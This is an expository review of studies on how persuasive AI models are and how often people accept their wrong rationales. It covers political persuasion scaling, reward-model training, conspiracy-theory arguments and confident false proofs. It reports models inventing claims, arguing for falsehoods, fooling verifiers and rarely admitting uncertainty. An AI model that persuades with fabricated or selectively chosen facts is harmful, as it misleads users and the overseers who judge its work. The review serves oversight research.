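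The game also worked only within a certain range of model sizes. When the verifier was as large as the solver, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the solver could predict its mistakes. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the solver's computation, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of this failure. They also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a solver's work, in which case a small verifier of fixed size would stop being useful as solvers grow.

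## How political persuasion grows with model size and training

Kirchner and colleagues had only ten people judge their deceptive maths solutions. Studies of political persuasion have tested up to two dozen models on tens of thousands of participants, which is enough to measure how persuasion changes with model size. But most political positions are neither true nor false, so participants usually have no wrong answer to accept or reject.

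### Opinions without an answer key

Participants rate their agreement with a position, such as abolishing the US electoral college, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of them first read a persuasive message or talk to a model that argues for the position. A control group does not. The persuasive effect is

effect = average agreement of persuaded participants − average agreement of the control group.

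An effect of 5 percentage points means that persuaded participants ended up 5 points higher on the scale, on average.

These studies bear on wrong rationales because the models defend policies with statements about costs, numbers and past events, which researchers can check. If false statements persuade people as much as true ones, a judge who relies on a model's reasons has little protection against bad ones.

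These results are only indirect evidence about wrong rationales, because the researchers asked participants for an opinion and gave them no reason to look for errors, whereas a judge's job is to find them. A false statement also matters less in a political case, since a policy can be sensible even if one argument for it is false, while a single wrong step usually ruins a maths solution.

### A logarithmic curve for single messages

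In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected what they describe as the first detailed data on how persuasion changes with model size (*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, 2024). They had 24 models write three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US political issues, 720 messages in all. Most of the 25,982 American participants read one message before giving their opinion, while a control group read none.

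The 22 open models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned all of them on the same 10,000 general examples, so differences in post-training could not explain the results. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models whose developers had not published their sizes. The researchers assumed each had 300 billion parameters and checked that larger guesses gave similar results.

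Persuasion rose with the logarithm of size. If P is the number of parameters in billions, the fitted curve is

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(P / 37.9).

A model of the sample's average size, 37.9 billion parameters, therefore moved opinion by 5.77 points. Making a model ten times larger adds 2.9 points (1.26 × ln(10)), and doubling its size adds 0.9.

The researchers call this sharply diminishing returns, because each extra billion parameters adds less than the one before. Growing from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and the next 2.9 points require growth from 70 to 700 billion. But developers often multiply the scale of their models from one generation to the next, and on a logarithmic curve, each increase by the same factor adds the same number of points.

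Direct comparisons between models are better evidence that persuasion was levelling off. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed messages written by people.

In the published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared the logarithmic curve with four others. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens at the top. It predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the assumed size of the commercial models, would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than those models. The original logarithmic curve predicts a gain of 5.8 points at that size.

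The data give little basis for choosing between a log-logistic curve, which levels off as models grow, and a logarithmic curve, which keeps rising. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one. They estimate a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages, but they had not trained any model to persuade, and they expect that such training could raise the ceiling.

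### Staying on topic

The researchers also looked for what the larger models did better. They scored each message on "task completion", giving one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Of the features they examined, including length, readability and emotional language, only task completion significantly predicted persuasion. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated effect, and persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3.

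Model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion after adjusting for task completion. The commercial models already had perfect task completion scores, so increasing their size further could not raise those scores.

Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this analysis was exploratory. Size and task completion rise together, and another skill that improves with them could be the real cause.

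The result fits the experiments with assigned answers. Weak consultants often revealed that their answer was wrong by conceding or drifting towards the other answer, which would have lost them a point for task completion. Wrong rationales become more convincing as models stop making such mistakes, but that source of improvement ends once the mistakes are gone.

### Size in conversation

A 200-word message gives a capable model little room to use its knowledge, so *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested models in conversation with people. Its three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and involved 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 UK adults. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their opinions before and after.

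Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a single message when the persuader was GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive when it was the larger GPT-4.5. An earlier study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues give more weight to their own result because their study was much larger.

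This time they measured scale by the computation used in training, which depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so the two studies' slopes are in different units.

| Models | Extra persuasion per tenfold increase in computation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 base models | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
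| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The pooled estimate is a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. A hundredfold increase would therefore add about 3.2 points, with an interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.3. The average condition in the study moved opinion by 9.4 points, so this would make a model about a third more persuasive.

The last row of the table leaves open whether scale still mattered for leading models. Its interval includes both zero gain and a gain as large as the one for open models. Developers also train their models in different and mostly undisclosed ways, which can easily hide an effect of scale.

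In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are equal in scale. Based on the pooled slope, a developer would need about 160 times more computation to get the same improvement from scale alone. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, both of which the researchers think are considerably larger.

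### Training on what changed people's minds

As far as the researchers know, OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o politically persuasive. To see what deliberate training could achieve, the researchers tried two training methods on the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, a difference that chance could explain.

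The other method used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This is best-of-N selection, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, except that the reward model had learned from people's reactions. The method raised persuasion by 2.32 points on average. The small Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

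Reward models gave leading commercial models a much smaller gain, averaging 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model little to choose from.

A smaller experiment suggests the opposite about fine-tuning. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in stages and tested it on 835 people in the United States. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation, a further stage that trains the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03.

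The contrast may be due to the models' different starting points. Before fine-tuning their model on arguments, Dalmiere and colleagues had trained it on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests. The fine-tuning may then have taught it to write a proper argument, a skill that the Llama models in the larger study already had. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, texts by GPT-4 changed people's views no more than a neutral text did, so the results may not carry over to other set-ups.

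### More facts per conversation

Prompts mattered about as much as reward models. In the larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts, most of them drawn from theories of persuasion. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, both worked worse than this basic prompt. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

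The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the study's conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

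The reward model fits the same pattern because it increased both the persuasiveness of the Llama models and the number of claims they made, even though it was not explicitly trained to favor facts.

### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

To check whether the claims were true, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 of them from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted those above 50 as accurate.

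To test the method, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages. The automated accuracy ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.84, and the counts of claims correlated at 0.87. All of those messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the method works on other models.

By this measure, 81% of all claims were accurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

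| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o, compared with the older version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama 3.1 with a reward model, compared with no reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on persuasive conversations, compared with no such fine-tuning | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

The information prompt also reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. Accuracy fell less for the older, less persuasive GPT-4o.

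Newer models were not reliably more accurate than older ones. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model. GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, had an inaccuracy rate about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's.

GPT-4.5's accuracy differed by 12 to 16 points between two experiments that used the same issues, so comparing these levels across experiments is risky. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 were in the same experiment, as were the two versions of GPT-4o.

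Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so a more capable model need not argue less truthfully. Accuracy often fell when developers or researchers used post-training or prompts to make a model more persuasive, although fine-tuning on persuasive conversations improved it.

The researchers also used statistical predictions to find the 500 conversations likely to be the most persuasive, given their combination of model, prompt and training. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points. They contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, across the whole study. This means they averaged between six and seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one across the study, and 15 or 16 accurate claims, compared with about five.

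### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. This result better supports the explanation that models invent facts because they produce so many claims than the explanation that invented facts make models more persuasive.

The researchers also explicitly told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. It was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference was not significant (−0.73 points). This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A change that small was very unlikely to have a visible effect on opinion, whether false claims help or hurt persuasion.

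A judge needs false claims to be less persuasive than true ones, so it is not enough that they are no more persuasive. A later study by several of the same researchers provides some evidence on whether they are less persuasive.

### Expert humans and faster models

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that language models can match people at persuasion. With only 12 estimates, they could not attribute the wide variation in results between studies to any single factor, including the choice of model.

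More recent models have been more persuasive still. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Three of the experiments concerned UK policy and compared human persuaders with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models were given the information prompt from the earlier study. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

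| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than a control group, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 6.6 pence more.

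The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

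The number of claims again looks like the main reason. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the AI had no significant lead.

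The restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages all at once, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. When the researchers included both claims and words in one model, claims were the better predictor. Emphatic wording could not explain the AI's lead, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did. Schoenegger and colleagues had suggested that explanation for a language model that was more persuasive than people paid to succeed.

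Size matters less than training and prompts partly because the AI's advantage comes from producing facts quickly. A model of moderate size can already do this faster than any person, and a prompt or a reward model can make it produce more facts.

### A judge who cannot check every claim

The same study contains the most direct evidence on whether people discount false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with persuasion. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

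Participants were not told to check anything, so a motivated judge would probably do better. But as the number of claims grows, even a careful judge may not have time to check them all.

Suppose a wrong answer depends on one false claim, and the judge has time to check three claims at random. The judge has a 25% chance of checking the false one if the rationale contains 12 claims, as the restricted AI's conversations did, and an 8% chance if it contains 37.

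Extra claims hide an error less well when errors are spread throughout the rationale. If a fifth of the claims are false, three checks will find at least one false claim about half the time, whether the rationale is long or short (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). An error is hardest to find in a long rationale that is accurate except for the claim the answer depends on. Larger models with the same post-training made fewer false claims, so scale could bring their wrong rationales closer to this case. A judge can focus on the claims the answer depends on, but identifying and checking them takes some of the expertise the judge lacks.

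Making more claims could also raise acceptance of right answers, but political studies cannot test this. In the story experiments, the right answer had an advantage because the text usually supported it better and software verified the quotations. Without verification, a model that lacks evidence can invent it, and the fall in accuracy under the information prompt suggests that models do so.

The story experiments probably understate the problem, because the researchers capped the length of the arguments and so limited how many claims a judge had to consider. Chatbots in ordinary use have no such cap.

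Researchers disagree about how far effects measured in the laboratory carry over into everyday politics. The conversations in these experiments typically last 14 minutes, and few people would choose to discuss policy with a chatbot for that long. This doubt applies less to human feedback, because raters, like the participants in these experiments, are paid to read what a model writes.

The effects on opinion also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading limits the political consequences of one conversation, but it would not protect training on raters' approval, because raters give their scores within minutes of reading the rationale.

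## Frontier models instructed to argue for false claims

Costello and colleagues had people discuss conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false, with models that argued for or against the theories. Unlike the political experiments, this study could test whether the truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. On average, the truth was no easier to argue for, except when the model was required to use accurate claims or refused to argue for the theory.

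### Arguing for and against a theory

The four experiments involved 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made the two directions hard to compare.

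Participants then discussed the theory with a model, usually sending four or five messages, and rated the theory again. In every experiment except the third, the prompt told the model to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence. The experiments had no control group without persuasion, because earlier studies with this design had found that beliefs barely changed after an unrelated conversation.

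| Experiment | Model | Participants | Change when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across four models | +23.2 | −17.1 |
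| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth model in the last experiment was GPT-5.2, which mostly declined to argue for the theories.

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o changed people's beliefs by about the same amount whether it argued for or against the theories. The confidence intervals are compatible with a truth advantage of up to about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. Among the newer models, Claude was more persuasive when arguing for the theories and Gemini when arguing against them. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that both gaps are slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Costello and colleagues conclude from the experiments that there is no consistent truth advantage in average belief change.

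### Large changes, corrections and public posts

The changes were distributed differently depending on which side the model argued, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory made many people slightly more inclined to believe it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to largely abandon it. Even a small shift can change the verdict of a judge who starts near 50, though.

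The false beliefs were also easy to correct. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, from a model that had been told the first one was instructed to mislead. People rating a model's answers normally get no such warning or rebuttal.

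In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22 points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. A rater's verdict is private, so persuasion probably affects it more as it affected the belief ratings than as it affected the posts.

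Participants viewed the AI more favourably when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of arguments for a theory at 4.1 out of 5 and arguments against it at 3.8. They also reported learning more from the model that argued for the theory, found it more collaborative, and gained more trust in AI. The researchers point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against one was challenging their judgement. Training a model on these ratings would have rewarded it for supporting the conspiracy theories.

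### Verdicts on COVID-19 claims

The experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gives an acceptance rate, which a belief scale does not. In it, 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. They gave a first verdict, questioned a GPT-4o consultant that argued for a randomly chosen side, and gave a final verdict. The consultant had access to reference sources and was supposed to cite them.

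Over 448 consultancies, judges' accuracy went from 61% to 60%, but when the consultant was wrong, it fell from 61% to 37%. The table gives these results as the share of judges who accepted the consultant's side, calculated from the study's breakdown of the sessions.

| Consultant's side | Accepted before the consultancy | Accepted after it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% (T) | +22 |
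| Wrong | 39% | 63% (F) | +24 |

The consultant was about as good at moving judges towards wrong answers as towards right ones, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed.

An F of 63% is much higher than the 33% to 38% estimated for the strongest consultants that Khan and colleagues tested on people. Unlike those consultants, the COVID-19 consultant clearly made people more likely to accept a wrong answer than they were without help. Khan and colleagues' judges had been screened and were given verified quotations, which may explain the difference.

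Judges who initially disagreed with the consultant switched more often when it was right (about 75%) than when it was wrong (51%). The overall changes were still nearly equal because most judges started with the right answer, so a wrong consultant had more people to convert. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large, but better arguments may not be the cause. Judges who started with the right answer may have had better reasons for it and been harder to persuade.

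The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 points when it argued for the wrong one, compared with people who took the quiz alone. In a follow-up with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3, an open Chinese model, raised accuracy by 8 points and lowered it by 17.5 in the same two conditions. Most people were right without help, so here too accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

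Debate did better than consultancy, as it had on the reading tasks. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% when two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other. Most of the benefit went to judges with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct first verdict in 23% of consultancies but 9% of debates. Sceptical judges did about 5 points better with debate than with consultancy, a difference that chance could explain.

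Consultancy also left judges too confident. The study used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

### A prompt to use only accurate claims

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker with web access then rated its claims. When the model argued for a theory, the share of its supporting claims that were false fell from 23% in the second experiment to 6% under the new prompt.

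The prompt cut the increase in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective. Those arguments therefore changed belief by over 6 points more than arguments for the theories did.

Part of the reason is that in 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for a theory, it did not really try, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Since the average change over all conversations was +4.6, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest.

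Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to these failures to comply, but judging by their figures, weaker arguments mattered at least as much. The effect fell from about 12 points to about 8 even in conversations where the model did argue for the theory, and its failures to comply account for the other 3 points or so of the drop. Among conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, the truth advantage was 3.1 points, only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers did not preregister this experiment and call its results exploratory.

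The truth constraint did not remove the effect, because a model can still mislead people by choosing which true statements to present, as the human consultant did when arguing about *The Cool War*. In the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A judge who checked every claim in those conversations would have found few errors but could still have accepted a false conclusion.

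The prompt is also a weak safeguard against deliberate misuse, because anyone who writes their own prompt can leave the instruction out. Costello and colleagues present the prompt as a proof of concept that developers could build on.

### What a model can do and what it will do

GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had a truth constraint, although its prompt allowed it to invent evidence. It argued for the conspiracy theory in 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5%, and openly refused in most of the remaining conversations. As a result, participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

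The researchers measured compliance with a test from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), in which a separate model reads a conversation and decides whether the persuader tried to persuade. The result doesn't depend on whether the attempt worked, so the test measures willingness to persuade separately from skill.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
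|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards, so its safety training made almost no difference. Among the three newer models that usually complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief in the theories the most. This may be a coincidence, since there were only three models, but it fits the earlier finding from political persuasion that false claims are not what makes a model persuasive.

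A model can also seem less persuasive when arguing for false claims than for true ones because it is sometimes unwilling to argue for the false ones. Gemini did not argue for the theory in 12% of the conversations where it was told to. If belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, as it did when GPT-4o failed to comply, Gemini must have raised belief by about 20 points in the rest. Noncompliance would then explain almost half of the 9-point gap between Gemini's effects when told to argue for and against the theory.

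GPT-5.2's result provides little evidence of how well it could mislead people, because it usually refused to argue for false claims. Its developer, or someone who retrained it to remove its refusals, might find it as persuasive as the other models. The researchers tested a retrained version only of GPT-4o, which rarely refused even before retraining.

### Whether more capable models mislead better

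Costello and colleagues' data weakly suggest that newer models are more persuasive. With the same prompts, the three newer models that complied raised belief by 16 to 23 points, compared with 12 for standard GPT-4o. When arguing the other way, they lowered it by 17 to 25 points, compared with 13. If persuasiveness has grown, it seems to have grown about equally in both directions.

The comparison does not control for model size or training. The models come from different companies that do not publish their sizes, and separately recruited groups talked to the older and newer ones. The newer models also wrote about twice as much per conversation (2,580 words against 1,250). In the political experiments, limiting the AI to human length and speed eliminated its advantage over coached debaters, so length could account for much of the difference here. The COVID-19 study is even less informative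 on this point because participants heard only from GPT-4o.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) makes a wider comparison, running nine published tests of persuasion on 15 models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, each model had to write paragraphs of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to a factual question. GPT-4.1-mini, instead of a human judge, read each paragraph and answered the question. The writing model succeeded if the reply contained the wrong answer.

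More capable models did worse on this test, with a correlation of −0.57 between success and general capability as measured by two standard benchmarks. This was mainly because they more often declined the task, either by refusing openly or by quietly correcting the falsehood. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of the paragraphs, while the lowest rate for any model was 12%.

The models ranked differently when Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol then succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. But it had corrected the falsehood in 64% of its paragraphs, so its overall success rate would be about 33% (0.36 × 0.91) if those corrections never misled the reader. A model that always complied and had the median success rate would score 63%. The overall rate can therefore make a model seem about half as dangerous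 as one that is much worse at misleading readers when it complies.

The 91% may overstate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol is. Each model in effect chose which falsehoods to defend, and the models that declined more often may have defended only the more believable ones. GPT-4.1-mini may also accept a paragraph that a person would question.

Other tests would produce a different ranking. Among the five models the researchers class as frontier, the average correlation between rankings from different tests was zero. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success, and note that developers can measure ability alone by testing a model before its final safety training.

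In all of these experiments, researchers told the model which side to defend. Refusing to defend a false claim and following an instruction to be accurate both require the model to recognize that the claim is false. Neither would stop a model from giving a confident rationale for a mistake it hasn't recognized.

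## Whether people notice the ordinary mistakes of larger models

Most wrong answers people see in practice come from models that were asked for the correct answer. Such a model picks its own answer, so a higher F may reflect which mistakes remain, as with the invented models A and B, as well as how convincingly the model defends them. Much of the research on ordinary mistakes examines the mistakes themselves or has other models read them. Fewer studies have people judge them, and these rarely compare larger models with smaller ones.

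### Wrong answers in place of refusals

When a model declines to answer, the judge can't accept a wrong answer by mistake. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in September 2024, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others found that newer models declined less often. They tested OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and BLOOM, an open family of models from the scientific community.

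The Universitat Politècnica de València's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* reports that recent models were much more likely to give a wrong answer than to avoid a question they were unsure of. People tend to avoid problems beyond their ability, but the models did not decline more often as questions got harder. They were less accurate on tasks that people find hard, but they also failed on some easy ones, and newer models had improved mainly on the hard tasks. A judge therefore cannot safely check only the answers to hard questions.

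People who judged the models' answers could tell which tasks were hard but still frequently accepted wrong results on them, even though they were free to answer "I'm not sure". Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. As Futurism describes it, that range covers every kind of misjudgement, so it is not the same as F.

The university relates people's mistakes to the difficulty of the task, not the size of the model. Its findings therefore support the claim that people accept wrong answers to hard questions, but not that a larger model's wrong answers are harder to reject. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reported that people are more likely to take the errors of smarter chatbots at face value, but the university describes no such comparison.

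Judges can still accept more errors when a model answers more questions, even if F stays the same. Suppose a model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its successor answers all 100, getting 75 right and 25 wrong. If judges accept 30% of each model's wrong answers, accepted errors rise from 3 to 7.5 per 100 questions. F might well rise too, because the questions the older model declined are probably harder for the judges as well.

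The models in the Nature study are now several generations old. The researchers saw the same problems in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have also been replaced. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) found that much stronger models also rarely decline to answer. It tested them on 77 research-level problems collected from mathematicians, with access to web search and mathematical software. In the updated results, GPT-5.4 solved 49% of the problems completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%. When the models were stuck, they almost never reported it. Instead, they wrote convincing but wrong proofs and frequently relied on published results that do not exist.

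GPT-5.4 made no progress on only 9% of the problems and partly succeeded on another 42%. Anyone reading those proofs had to work out where a partly sound argument failed.

### Mistakes that people would make themselves

Stronger models' errors may also look more like people's own. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this on 38 models with 383 logic problems, basing their predictions on the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means relating to questions). The theory holds that people consider several possible answers to a question and use new information to choose among them. This is efficient, but it can lead them to discard a possibility that the information did not rule out. They can recover it by asking further questions.

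One example concerns a card game:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

In an earlier experiment, 60% of people thought it did. Sally's king fits the first possibility, so people settle on that one and forget the second. But Sally could have a king while John has a queen, another player has a jack and Mary has no ace.

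Richardson and colleagues generated their problems by randomly altering standard patterns of reasoning, and kept those for which the theory predicted a fallacy. They set the problems in 12 invented contexts, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that a model could not rely on familiar facts or remembered examples. In each prompt, they asked what followed and mentioned that perhaps nothing did. Software then checked whether the model's conclusion followed logically and, if it did not, whether it was the one the theory predicted.

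The share of a model's wrong answers that were predicted fallacies tended to be higher for models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings (rank correlation 0.360, p = 0.0265). For the 19 models with estimates of training compute, the correlation between this share and compute was 0.489.

A correlation of 0.36 is modest, since it means the ratings account for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking on fallacies. Higher-rated models also did not make fewer mistakes on these problems, where the average model gave a logically correct answer 40.6% of the time. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between the ratings and the proportion of all answers that were fallacies. Their evidence is therefore about the mix of errors, not how many human-like errors a stronger model makes.

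Chatbot Arena ratings also come from people's votes, so a model might earn a high rating partly because it reasons in ways that people find natural. The votes cannot explain the correlation with training computation, although that correlation was measured on half as many models. Richardson and colleagues suggest that models may learn fallacies from human writing or through RLHF, but do not claim to have found the cause.

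In an earlier test of OpenAI's models on classic reasoning problems, *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) found human-like fallacies in 18% of cases for GPT-3, 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. Nearly all of the increase came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it is little evidence of steady growth. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and models show similar inconsistencies on everyday problems, and that different models make much the same errors.

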